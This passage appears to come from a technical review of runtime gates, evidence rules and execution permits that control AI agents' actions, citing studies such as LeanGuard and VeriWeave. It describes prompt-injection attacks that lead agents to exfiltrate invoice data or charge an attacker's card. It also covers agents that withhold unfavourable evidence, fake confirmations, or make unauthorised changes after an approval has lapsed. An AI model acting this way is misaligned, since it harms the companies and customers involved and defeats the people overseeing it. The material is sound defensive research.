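If the checks run one after another, the lag reading expires at 7.4 seconds but the fencing check does not finish until 8.4 seconds, so the gate must refuse the promotion even though every check succeeded. He and Yu's scheduler works backwards from the moment of promotion and starts the lag check near the end, so all three results are available and fresh at 7.2 seconds.

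In general, the last check must finish early enough to leave time for verifying the evidence, issuing permission and carrying out the action before any of the evidence expires. Some requirements make this impossible. For example, if a check reads the database at the start, spends ten seconds analysing the result and has a freshness limit of eight seconds from the reading, its evidence expires before the analysis is finished. The company then needs a faster check or a longer limit.

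A long limit on the age of a reading is safe only if the fact changes slowly. He and Yu advise setting the limit no longer than the time in which the fact could change. Even a fresh reading can be false, for example if a server loses power just after the check.

They tested the scheduler on 1,200 simulated requests. A simpler scheduler also avoided shared faults but started each check as soon as it could.

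| Result | Planned backwards | As soon as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid evidence | 1,075 | 647 |
| Stale evidence | 12 | 440 |
| Refused because no plan could work | 113 | 113 |
| Average cost of a valid request | $0.15 | $0.14 |
| Average time for a valid request | 5.5 s | 4.2 s |

Planning backwards therefore produced far more usable evidence for about a cent more per valid request. He and Yu chose the delays, costs and faults in the simulation, so the size of the benefit on real systems is unknown. The benefit also depends on how long evidence stays fresh. In a smaller test, planning backwards succeeded in all 30 database requests and the simpler method in none. When evidence lasted one and a half times as long, the simpler method succeeded in 23.

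Checks can also time out. In 20 trials where a chosen check did so, a fixed plan never obtained enough evidence, while a scheduler that made a new plan succeeded in 18. Reusing evidence that was still fresh reduced the average cost from about $0.30 to $0.22.

Some checks are themselves risky. To find out whether a database could be restored, an agent might have to briefly freeze the database's storage and copy it, which could interrupt customers' orders. The gate should require evidence before allowing such a check, and gathering that evidence might require another risky check. He and Yu prevent an endless chain by requiring each check to be less risky than the action it supports, until the remaining checks are harmless enough to run without further evidence. The cost of the whole chain also matters, so a $1 check that first needs $100 of other checks is a worse choice than a $5 check that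 needs none.

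## How rules and evidence produce a decision

A request can match several rules, and the rules may conflict. Suppose an agent wants to send a customer file to a partner company. One rule allows transfers to partners, another requires a person to approve any transfer outside the company, and a third prohibits sending secret data outside. If the gate stopped at the first matching rule, its decision would depend on the order of the rules, and anyone who tidied up the file they are stored in could turn a denial into an approval.

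*VeriWeave Govern* avoids this with a fixed order of precedence:

1. If any matching rule prohibits the action, the gate denies it.
2. Otherwise, the gate sends the action to review if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule matches.
3. The gate allows whatever remains.

Adding a permissive rule therefore never overrides a prohibition. An action that no rule mentions goes to a person, which is milder than denying it outright but still stops it from running by default. The researchers sent these requests, among others, through the working system:

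| Request | What decides it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an internal document, with a current, signed policy reference | An allow rule matches and the evidence is complete | Allow |
| A request with an outdated reference | The evidence is unacceptable | Review |
| Deploy software to production, with complete papers | A rule requires review | Review |
| Send secret data outside the company | A prohibition and a review rule both match | Deny |
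| An operation that no rule covers | No rule matches | Review |

The production deployment came with an approved change record, test results and a rollback plan, but it was still sent to a person for approval. *VeriWeave Govern* argues that these documents show that the preparations are complete, but not that somebody accountable has accepted this deployment. The extra review is sensible if the reviewer considers something new, such as whether tonight is a bad time to deploy. If the reviewer only rereads the same documents, the second approval probably adds little, and the company could treat the approval in the change record as sufficient.

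### Ten weak documents and one required record

Suppose a database migration requires an approved change record. The agent submits ten other documents, including a chat message, a draft plan and a wiki page that mentions the migration. VeriWeave scores each document on features such as its authority, its signature and whether it is current, and rejects any that score too low. It then checks separately for each required type of evidence. Even if all ten documents passed the scoring, the change record would still be missing, so the request would go to review.

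The score determines only whether a document counts. It would be a poor basis for the whole decision, because a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the document is sound. In tests, the scores differed from the observed frequencies by about 23 percentage points on average.

*VeriWeave Govern* argues that an agent cannot gain an "allow" by withholding evidence. This is true of required records that support the action, because leaving one out leaves a requirement unmet. But an agent seems able to gain an "allow" by withholding a record that counts against the action, such as a failed test, unless the gate fetches the results itself.

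The researchers tested the system on GovernBench, a set of 60,000 synthetic cases from public administration, healthcare, finance, software engineering and office work. Some cases contained stale records, forged signatures or unknown actions. The system gave the correct answer in 98.9 percent of cases, with no false allows. The researchers then removed one control at a time:

| Control removed | False allows, as a share of all cases |
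|---|---|
| None | None observed |
| Evidence check | 28.7% |
| Precedence of prohibitions | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% |
| Rules that require review | 8.9% |
| Use of the rules in force at the time | 6.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.1% |

With the evidence check, 1.1 percent of cases had errors other than false allows. Without it, every error was a false allow. On this benchmark, the check prevented many false allows, but it probably also sent a few safe actions to review because it rejected good evidence.

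The 28.7 percent largely reflects how many of the benchmark's cases depended on evidence, because the program that generated the cases also generated the correct answers, using the same principles as the gate. GovernBench also cannot show when a company's rules are too cautious, although two people who labelled 150 separate cases considered some of VeriWeave's reviews unnecessary.

### Satisfied, violated or unknown

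When a request is missing a record, VeriWeave sends the request to a person, even if a program could fetch the record in a second. In Cognitive Admission Control, He and Yu's design, the gate returns a description of what is missing so that the agent can try again.

The gate first selects its requirements by rating the action's risk on six factors: how severe the harm could be, how far it could spread, how hard it would be to reverse, how uncertain the observations are, how much else depends on the system, and how plausible the harm is. The ratings are categories that the company defines, not measured probabilities. For example, a company might require only a lag reading to promote a standby in a test cluster, but require both a lag reading and a fencing record in production.

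If each requirement has a fixed risk threshold, raising the risk can add requirements but never remove one. This guarantee does not determine which of two actions needs more evidence when neither is riskier in every respect. For example, a promotion that affects many customers may be easier to reverse than a deletion that affects only a few. The guarantee also holds only if nothing except the risk changes. He and Yu give the example of an emergency flag that removes the requirement for a backup, even though the emergency may make the action riskier.

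The gate then gives each requirement one of three results. It is satisfied if acceptable evidence supports it, violated if acceptable evidence contradicts it, and unknown if the evidence is missing, stale or in conflict. The results determine what happens next:

- If any requirement is violated, the gate denies the action.
- If none is violated but a required approval is missing, the gate sends the request to a reviewer.
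- If only other evidence is missing, the gate returns a list of what it needs.
- If every requirement is satisfied, the gate allows the action.

The gate can also run out of time or budget, in which case it stops and the action does not run.

In the database promotion, the standby must have zero lag according to a reading no more than two seconds old, and the old primary must be fenced. Suppose a fencing record counts for ten seconds. The agent might then need four attempts:

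| Time of request | Zero lag | Old primary fenced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | Unknown: no reading | Unknown: no record | The gate asks for both |
| 14:03:03 | Satisfied: reading from 14:03:02 | Unknown: no record | The gate asks for a fencing record |
| 14:03:06 | Unknown: the reading is four seconds old | Satisfied: record from 14:03:05 | The gate asks for a new lag reading |
| 14:03:08 | Satisfied: reading from 14:03:07 | Satisfied: the record is three seconds old | Allow |

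If the reading at 14:03:07 had shown the standby 4,096 bytes behind, the first requirement would have been violated and the gate would have denied the promotion. If two equally trusted monitors had reported different lags, the result would have been unknown.

These two requirements still leave a gap. He and Yu acknowledge that a lag reading of zero does not rule out a later write, such as another order, before the old primary is fenced. In the table, the final lag reading comes after the fencing, so it covers every order the old primary accepted. But if the fencing record had arrived at 14:03:04, the gate could have allowed the promotion using the reading from 14:03:02. The company can close the gap by requiring a lag reading taken after the fencing.

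A rule that requires several sources also needs to handle disagreement carefully. Suppose three sources must confirm that the old primary is fenced, and three do, but a fourth reports that it is still accepting orders. In He and Yu's design, one negative report does not automatically outweigh the three positive ones, so the requirement could still be satisfied. Because a mistake here would be dangerous, the company should probably let one trusted source veto the promotion, which the design permits.

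### Why points are a poor substitute for requirements

If a rule awards points for evidence and allows the promotion when the total is high enough, it can allow a promotion without a fencing record. Suppose a fencing record is worth 40 points, a zero-lag reading 30 and each other healthy reading 10, and the promotion needs 80. A request with the fencing record, the lag reading and one other healthy reading gets 80. A request with no fencing record also gets 80 if it has the lag reading and five other healthy readings.

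Raising the threshold to 200 would not fix this, because the agent could then collect 17 healthy readings instead of five. If the total can keep growing while a required item is missing, it will eventually pass any fixed threshold, as He and Yu prove.

Capping the points can prevent this. If everything except the fencing record were worth at most 70 points in total, no request could reach 80 without it. But that makes the record a requirement, and it is clearer to write it as one.

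### Trials of Cognitive Admission Control

He and Yu tested their gate on 13 simulated database promotions, each with 30 variations in details such as server names. This gave 390 trials for each version of the gate. They compared it with a gate that checked only permissions, one that also checked live conditions just before the action, and versions of their own gate with parts removed.

| Version | Completed without harm | Harmful effects |
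|---|---|---|
| Permission checks only | 180 | 180 |
| Permission and live checks | 120 | 30 |
| Full system | 120 | 0 |
| Without final checks before the action | 120 | 30 |
| Without restrictions on the type of evidence | 120 | 30 |
| Without the check for shared faults | 120 | 30 |
| Without requests for missing evidence | 90 | 0 |

The full system and the live checks completed the same 120 tasks. All 30 harmful effects under the live checks came from one scenario, in which three sources approved the promotion but shared a fault, and the live checks had no rule about shared faults. The full system's advantage is therefore based on one constructed case, and its 30 variations are not 30 independent pieces of evidence.

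The permission-only gate completed more tasks, but 30 of its 180 completions came after the agent had lost its permission. Another 30 were safe promotions for which evidence was unavailable. The full system refused all 30, which shows that requiring evidence can block safe actions.

He and Yu built the scenarios around their own mechanism and used no language model, so the trials do not measure how often real agents would cause harm. The databases were also simulated. The tested rules required zero lag, a healthy standby and a valid plan for undoing the change, but the simulation did not test fencing, where the main danger lies in their own example.

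### Rules about earlier events

A requirement such as "read the lag after fencing the old primary" depends on the order of events, so the gate needs a record of what has already happened. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate with rules of this kind. People write the rules in Lean, the proof language that Ciliberto and colleagues also use.

LeanGuard allows a tool call only if all of these conditions hold:

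- At least one permit covers the call.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No prohibition applies to it.
- The gate can evaluate the relevant rules without an error.

The last condition matters when a rule contains "not". Suppose a rule allows a refund if the account is not suspended. If the account record is missing, a poorly written program might find no suspension and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the call. Unlike VeriWeave, it has no separate "review" outcome, but its requirements can include a customer's confirmation.

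Rules about the past use three operators:

| Operator | What it requires | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | Something was true at the preceding relevant event | The agent's last step on this order was to read its status |
| Once | A matching event happened earlier | The agent has identified the customer |
| Since | A condition has held continuously since an earlier event | The order has not changed since the customer confirmed |

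A rule can restrict each of its operators to a period of time or to events that concern the same customer or order. Without the second restriction, an agent that had read one order could use that event to justify changing another.

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches the formal meaning of the rules. Lean checks this proof when they build the policy, so the agent, unlike the one in Ciliberto and colleagues' system, does not have to supply a new proof with each call. The proof does not show that the rules express what the company wants. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft rules from written policies and then corrected them by hand, so the rules could still omit a requirement.

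The LeanGuard evaluation used five compact Qwen models. One benchmark contained 278 customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and phone companies. Another tested prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to redirect the agent. In an indirect attack, that text comes from material the agent reads while doing its task.

| Result | No gate | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
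| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed in the attack benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In the customer-service tests, agents without the LeanGuard gate made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect. Agents with the gate made none, because LeanGuard runs only calls that its rules allow. The more useful result is that enforcing the rules reduced completed tasks only slightly, if at all, since the small fall could be due to chance.

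The attack results look much less impressive because legitimate work also fell. In that benchmark, the agents had permission to read customers' records and public data but not to change anything, so neither attackers nor customers could make trades or bookings. In the medical tasks, the gate even blocked patient registration. With those tasks excluded, the success rate on legitimate tasks still fell from 60.2 to 24.3 percent.

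The telecom tasks are better evidence that the gate can separate attacks from legitimate work. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, while that of legitimate tasks went from 75.1 to 75.3 percent. However, few of the legitimate tasks required changes, so these results do not show how well the gate would work in a business whose agents need to make many changes.

In all 289 attacks that succeeded under LeanGuard, the harm was in the agent's reply, and there was no change for the gate to block. For example, the agent misreported a bill or asked for card details under a pretext. A gate that checks only tool calls does not cover these replies unless the agent has to send them through a governed tool.

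### Helping an agent after a denial

An agent that receives only "denied" often tries the same call again. LeanGuard can also return the rule the call broke and a hint for meeting it. In one example from Sankar and colleagues, an injected instruction leads a shop's agent to charge an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The gate denies the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. The hint is to ask the customer. After the customer confirms, the gate allows a corrected call.

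Across the customer-service tests, feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The number of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5 to 9.1 percent of all denied actions. Task success rose from 68.9 percent with a bare denial to 70.9 percent with feedback, but this difference could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with feedback, but in 35 of the 43 tasks that it completed only with bare denials, the run with feedback had no denials, so feedback could not have caused those failures.

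Telling an agent what evidence is missing is safer when the agent cannot fabricate that evidence. If a customer's confirmation has to come from a trusted screen, knowing that it is required does little to help the agent fake it. If the gate accepted the agent's own note as confirmation, the agent could use the feedback to write a false one.

Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for corrected versions of denied calls. Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can propose 40 and prove that the policy permits it. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to values in the call, such as the payment method. The search found a proved correction for 88 of these, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method.

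A customer may not want a correction that the rules permit. In 18 cases, the search changed the payment for a flight from a travel certificate to a card. The proof shows that the airline's rules permit the card, but the customer may prefer to cancel the change rather than spend more money. People also have to decide which edits preserve the customer's intent. The researchers ran the search only on recorded denials, so they do not know whether offering these corrections would help agents complete more tasks.

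### Permitted steps that lead to a forbidden result

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then request permission to email it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to read invoices, create files and email the auditor, so each step passes its own check, but together the steps send the auditor data that the user wanted to keep private.

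Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative violation in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The gate can detect a local violation, such as sending the file to a prohibited address, from the call itself, but it can detect a cumulative violation only by connecting the call with earlier events. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a shorter example, in which an agent reads a confidential document and then sends an external message.

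To detect such cases, Hossain and colleagues' monitor records where each file came from. When an agent creates a file *z* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor keeps the ancestry of all of them:

ancestry(*z*) ⊇ ancestry(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(*z*ₖ).

If the agent copies report.csv to summary.csv, the new file still has the invoice rows in its ancestry. This tracking is deliberately cautious, because the agent might read a sensitive file without copying anything from it.

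The monitor has to check how the agent produced the file, not only which data it came from. The totals that the auditor should receive also come from the invoice rows, so a ban on everything derived from those rows would block the legitimate email too. The monitor returns "unknown" if its record is incomplete, and in the tested setup the gate blocked unknown cases as well as violations.

In 120 runs with malicious instructions, the gate reduced the number of runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of earlier events.

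The monitor depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some of them, it caught 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking unknown cases reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7 percent. If a company adds a tool without recording its effects, the monitor could therefore both miss violations and block legitimate actions.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two systems that look for other connections. One matches patterns in graphs of agents' interactions, and the other checks the order of calls and how values pass between them.

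### Limits over an agent's history

For payments, a running total is often enough. It catches ten $150 refunds that would each pass a $200 limit per refund. In *AGATE* (2026), a permission can limit the amount of each call, the total amount and the number of uses. If the gate cannot determine the amount of a request, the request does not satisfy the permission.

The gate also has to count payments it has allowed that have not finished. Suppose an agent has spent $400 of a $500 daily limit and submits two $80 payments at once. If the gate checks both against the remaining $100, both pass and the total reaches $560. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the limit and reserving the money in one step. The first payment leaves $20, so the second fails. The protocol's daily, weekly and monthly totals all include reserved amounts.

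*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) instead uses an agent's history in a risk score. The protocol adds points for the type of operation, the sensitivity of the resource, the circumstances and the agent's recent behaviour, up to 100. At the standard setting, it allows actions that score 39 or less, reviews those from 40 to 69 and denies those at 70 or above. Points are never negative, so an agent cannot offset a risk by collecting favourable evidence.

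In one test, an agent submitted 500 identical transfer requests, each with a basic score of 35. A gate with the same scoring but no history allowed all 500. With history, the result was very different:

| Requests | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | Allow |
| 3–10 | 50, after 15 points for repetition | Review |
| 11–13 | 70 or more, after another 20 points for frequency | Deny |
| 14–500 | Not needed | Blocked after three denials |

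The protocol would also stop a legitimate payroll agent that made 500 similar payments from one account, unless the company adjusted its settings. The score does not depend on the amount. In a demonstration with a language model, a $50 transfer and a $9,999 transfer both scored 80. Counting requests helps against runaway agents, but a company that wants to limit its losses also needs to track the total amount transferred.

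When a risk score depends on how often an agent makes requests, it also depends on which requests are counted together. In an earlier version of the protocol, 11 harmless reads of public data raised the score of a later, unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, which changed the decision from "review" to "deny". Fernandez corrected this by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, operation and resource. But an agent can now keep each count low by spreading its requests across many resources, so a company may also need limits on broader groups of requests.

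### A shared limit for many agents

The same problem arises when a company has many agents. In a test of Fernandez's protocol with identical requests, each agent got exactly two approvals before review began. A thousand agents would therefore get 2,000 approvals without any of them exceeding its own limit.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. When a supplier's price suddenly rises, all the agents have the same reason to buy immediately. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulations, by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents, the losses at risk were 48 times the same $250,000 limit.

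The proposed remedy is a shared budget for losses that the company could not recover. Before each purchase, the gate reserves an amount from the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company, and it denies the purchase if any of them has too little left. The simulated company can recover 75 percent of an order's value on average, but recovery varies, so the gate reserves 52 percent, which covers the loss in 95 percent of cases. For a $40,000 order, the gate would reserve $20,800. Twelve such orders would bring the amount reserved to $249,600, and the gate would deny the thirteenth.

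With the correct charges, the shared budget kept losses within the limit in every simulation. Stopping the agents after losses had reached the limit worked less well, because some purchases were already final. When news of the losses arrived late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

The budget also blocked useful purchases. It allowed only 14 percent of those proposed during the rush, and routine purchases afterwards had to wait for a new budget. Letting an authorised reviewer approve up to 50 exceptions restored 93 percent of the purchases after the rush. This put another $75,000 at risk, though the exceptions were deliberate and recorded.

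Setting the charges is the hardest part. When the gate reserved half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of simulations. The event that prompts the purchases can also make them harder to reverse. When average recovery fell from 75 to 25 percent during the rush, losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of simulations, even though the budget's records showed no problem. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the gate detected the change almost immediately. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend setting charges too high rather than too low, since blocked purchases are easier to notice than hidden losses.

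## Keeping an approval valid until the action runs

A gate can correctly approve an action that is no longer justified when it runs, because the facts may change in between. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance claim. An agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior review, so the agent's approval no longer justifies the payment.

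The agent could reread the claim just before paying, but it might not. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models whose instructions stated the authorisation rule. When the models received timely notice that an approval no longer held, those from the GPT, Fable and Sonnet families avoided nearly all unauthorised changes, and the other two avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly finished their tasks by making unauthorised changes, even when reading the current record would have revealed the problem.

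### Recording what an approval relied on

Bhadane and colleagues propose that software outside the agent keep a list of every fact behind a decision. For the $4,800 payout, the list might look like this:

| Fact | Value at approval |
|---|---|
| Estimated loss | $4,800 |
| Limit without senior review | Below $5,000 |
| Agent's authority | May approve this type of claim |
| Required documents | All present |
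| Version of the claims rules | 12 |

Later events go into a log that keeps every earlier entry. If an event changes anything on the list, the software cancels the permission to pay and makes a new decision. Here the new estimate changes the first line, so the claim goes to review. A note about the customer's preferred language would change nothing on the list, so the permission would remain valid.

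The record of the approval remains because the agent did approve the claim. Bhadane and colleagues separate this approval from an "allowance", their name for an execution permit. Only the allowance ends. If a correction later returns the estimate to $4,800, the old allowance stays cancelled and the software has to decide again.

As Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge, the gate could also catch this case more simply, by comparing the latest estimate with the limit just before paying. The list is more useful when a check of the current facts alone would pass. In their second example, an agent prepares insurance for a commercial property worth $8.2 million. A senior underwriter, who decides whether the insurer should accept the risk, reviews three exceptions to the company's guidelines and approves. An inspector then reports a fourth. A rule that requires only a senior underwriter's approval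 would still be met. The list shows that the underwriter considered only three exceptions, so the software withholds the insurance until somebody has dealt with the fourth.

This works only if the list is complete. If nobody recorded that the approval depended on the inspection, a new inspection report would not cancel the approval. The new facts also have to be recorded in the log, so a revised estimate in an unread email has no effect on the payment.

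### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 sequences of events that they wrote by hand, 27 of which contained a failure. They used scripted proposals instead of a live agent. The comparison system made each decision once and did not recheck it.

| Result | Decides once | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals caught, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before they ran | 0 | 14 |
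| Effects compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers built the comparison system without a re-check, so its result in the first row was bound to be zero. Both systems caught the eight failures that already existed when the agent made its proposal. The replay did not include a gate that applies the current rules just before each action, although Bhadane and colleagues say such a gate could detect many of the same changes. The results therefore show that the software follows its design, but not that it works better than this simpler alternative.

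In the one compensated case, the facts changed after the software had correctly released the action but before the effect was complete, so another check before release would not have helped.

Re-checking also made more work for people, who received 14 of the 43 proposed actions instead of 5. The system held one clean case because the amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same limit. The company could avoid such holds by recording only that the amount was below the limit, but the gate might then pay the old amount.

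A system that cancels permissions after any change to the case would create even more work. The researchers tested such a system on five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events. It made 74 new decisions and cancelled five permissions unnecessarily, whereas the system with the list of relevant facts did neither. Both systems caught the same 15 invalid approvals in the main test. The researchers knew which facts mattered because they had written the cases, but a real insurer would have to work this out for each kind of decision.

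### What an execution permit contains

An approval can also fail because it covers a different action from the one that runs. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories (published notices of flaws) for three agent products whose developers had since fixed the flaws. In five, an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it changed. In the other 12, the facts had not changed, but the approval did not cover the action that ran.

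An execution permit therefore has to identify the action as well as limit how long the permission lasts. He and Yu describe a permit whose main parts might look like this for the insurance payment:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | A digest of "pay $4,800 for claim 314 to account 0192" |
| Subject | The claims agent |
| Supporting evidence | A digest of the list that matches each requirement to its evidence |
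| Conditions to re-check | The estimate is still $4,800 |
| Version of the rules | 12 |
| Expiry | 12:01:00 |
| Single-use number | 8f27c1 |
| Signature | The gate's, covering everything above |

When the agent presents the permit, the gate checks the signature, the time and the conditions, and compares the requested action with the approved one. It also confirms that the agent is the one named in the permit and still has permission to act. If the gate cannot evaluate a condition, it refuses the action.

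He and Yu also consider permits that cover a range of actions, such as payments of up to $5,000. Such a permit must limit more than the amount, because a payment to another customer needs evidence about that customer's claim and account. Their working system issues permits for exact actions only and requires a new decision if the proposal changes.

The permit must expire no later than its earliest-expiring piece of evidence:

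permit expiry ≤ min(time of each reading + its freshness limit).

Suppose the insurer reads the estimate at 12:00:00 and treats that reading as valid for 60 seconds. At 12:00:20 it confirms the customer's bank account, and treats the confirmation as valid for 120 seconds. The reading expires at 12:01:00 and the confirmation at 12:02:20, so the permit ends at 12:01:00. If the permit lasted until the later time, the insurer could pay at 12:02:00 using an estimate it had read two minutes earlier.

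The permit may have to end even sooner, because He and Yu also limit it by the expiry of the agent's own permission and by any maximum lifetime the company sets for permits. If the gate issues this permit at 12:00:25 and the maximum is 30 seconds, the permit ends at 12:00:55. When evidence comes from machines whose clocks may disagree, the gate must also subtract the possible error.

An expiry time does not protect against earlier changes. The estimate could rise at 12:00:30, when the permit still has 25 seconds left, so the gate also has to re-check the estimate when the agent uses the permit.

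The single-use number prevents the agent from using one permit for two payments. Before sending the payment, the gate changes the number's status from "unused" to "used". If the company runs several copies of the gate, they need a shared record of used numbers, and each copy has to check and change the status in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies could both find the number unused and send the payment. The record also has to survive a restart. In He and Yu's test, eight processes tried to use the same number at once, and only one succeeded.

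These checks take little time. On one computer, the whole process typically took about 5 milliseconds with one requirement and 26 milliseconds with eight. These times include saving the used number to disk, but not gathering the evidence or carrying out a real action.

### Between the last check and the effect

Suppose the gate confirms the estimate and sends the payment request, and the payment system acts 300 milliseconds later. A new estimate could arrive in between. Checking again just before sending shortens this gap but does not eliminate it. He and Yu distinguish three ways to handle the gap.

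The first approach is to accept the gap and re-check only at the gate. This needs no changes to the target, the system that carries out the action. Bhadane and colleagues also block new entries to their log between the final check and the call to the target. This keeps the log consistent with the decision, but a change can still occur after the call, as in their compensated case.

The second is to have the target enforce the conditions. The gate sends the conditions with the request, and the target checks them in the same step as it makes the change. A claims database could do this with a command such as:

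```sql
UPDATE claims
SET status = 'released for payment'
WHERE claim_id = 314 AND version = 7;
```

If every new estimate increases the version number, an estimate that arrives before the command runs moves the claim to version 8, and the command changes nothing. This check protects only the facts that the version number covers. If the agent's authority is recorded in a separate staff directory, the database can release the payment even if someone has just withdrawn that authority.

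Santos-Grueiro favours enforcement at the target that covers the whole justification for the action, including the approval and the facts behind it. The target either checks the justification as it makes the change or uses up a short-lived, single-use permit as part of making it. In the tests, this stopped changes that an earlier check had approved but that had since lost their authority.

The third is a full transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or all fail. With strict enough isolation, the result is as if nobody else had been changing the data at the same time. If the estimate, the agent's authority and the permit's status are in one database, a transaction can check them, use the permit and release the payment together. Separate systems need a way to coordinate, which an outside bank is unlikely to offer.

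Transactions do not replace admission rules. He and Yu point out that a database migration can be free of conflicts with other work and still lack the backup that the rules require. An approved migration may also conflict with another transaction, and the database then has to stop it.

For the insurance payment, a sensible compromise is to release the claim in a transaction in the insurer's own database, then send the payment to the bank. The insurer still needs a way to handle an uncertain result from the bank.

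### When the reply never arrives

Suppose the connection drops just after the gate sends the $4,800 payment request. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid the customer and lost the connection before it could reply. The gate gets no reply in either case, so it cannot distinguish between them. If it sends the request again, the customer may receive $9,600, but if it treats the payment as complete, the customer may receive nothing.

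A crash inside the gate causes a similar problem. He and Yu's gate marks the permit as used before sending the action, so a crash between these steps can lose the action. The opposite order would be worse for payments, because a crash after sending could leave the permit unused and allow a second payment. Somebody can request a lost payment again, but a duplicate may be hard to recover.

Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, sets out a fuller procedure. Once the gate has approved an action, it takes these steps:

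1. It marks the permission as used, or reserves the necessary amount from a budget.
2. It saves a record that it is about to send the action. The record includes the exact action and an identifier for this attempt.
3. It sends the action.
4. It records the outcome as "executed", "failed" or "indeterminate".

If the gate crashes after the second step, it finds a record without an outcome when it restarts and must treat the outcome as indeterminate, even though it may never have sent anything. Schrock allows the outcome "failed" only when there is reliable evidence that the action had no effect, and a timeout or an error in the gate's own software is not enough.

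An indeterminate payment stays closed until the bank provides an authenticated answer that matches the original amount, account and identifier. Neither the agent's assurance nor an unauthenticated notification counts. Any reserved money stays reserved or counts as spent. If the bank confirms that it did not pay, the insurer may try again, but only with a new request that goes through the required checks.

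Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. Bhadane and colleagues allow retries with such a key after a new decision. Schrock also wants the gate to send a key where the service supports one, but forbids a retry while the outcome is unknown. Forbidding the retry is safer if the service forgets old keys, but it may delay a payment that a retry could have settled in a second.

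He and Yu's gate takes the same cautious approach. In 30 of their simulated promotions, the database changed but the reply was lost. Each time, the gate reported an uncertain outcome and did not retry.

### Tying an approval to one action

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of requirements for permits called Execution Grants. In its example, a company's treasury asks an agent to transfer at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice. The request leaves some details open, so the agent's software turns it into one exact transfer of 7,500 USDC to Alice, from a named account, over a named network, with a maximum fee of 25 units.

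The gate then checks this transfer against a basic limit of 10,000 and a stricter operational limit of 9,000. Operational rules can add restrictions but cannot remove the basic ones. The gate also requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account has enough money and that the required people have approved. The resulting grant covers only this transfer, so the company needs a new decision if somebody changes "Alice" to "Bob" or raises the maximum fee.

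Schrock's draft also ties the evidence to one exact action. As in Schrock's separate draft on evidence chains, the gate determines the action itself instead of relying on the agent's description. Schrock warns that a request's meaning can change while its wording stays the same, as when someone moves the label "4.2" to different software. Branch names, exchange rates and a service's default settings can cause the same problem.

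The two designs differ most in when they use up the permission:

| Question | Execution Grant profile | Action Evidence Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| When does the gate use up the permission? | In the same indivisible step as the final check and the effect | After the decision and before sending the action |
| Can the facts change between the final check and the effect? | No, if the target meets this requirement | Yes, when a separate service carries out the action |
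| What happens if the outcome is unknown? | The grant has no state for this | The action stays closed until reliable evidence settles the outcome |

Wu and colleagues' profile gives stronger protection if the company controls the target, as it does with its own database. Schrock's procedure is more practical for an outside bank because it does not require the gate and the bank to act in a single step.

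The Execution Grant profile can also be too strict. It requires the recorded circumstances to be the same when the agent uses the grant, and in the example these include the account's balance. A deposit of 2,000 USDC would not make the transfer riskier, but it would block the grant by changing the balance.

Wu and colleagues tested the profile with a small program. All 34 decision cases and 15 checks on the handling of grants gave the expected results. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests to use the same grant ran at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant ran at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no action ran after a revocation. Because these tests took place inside one program, where a single lock controlled both the grant and a simulated effect, they do not show that a company could get the same protection from a separate payment service.

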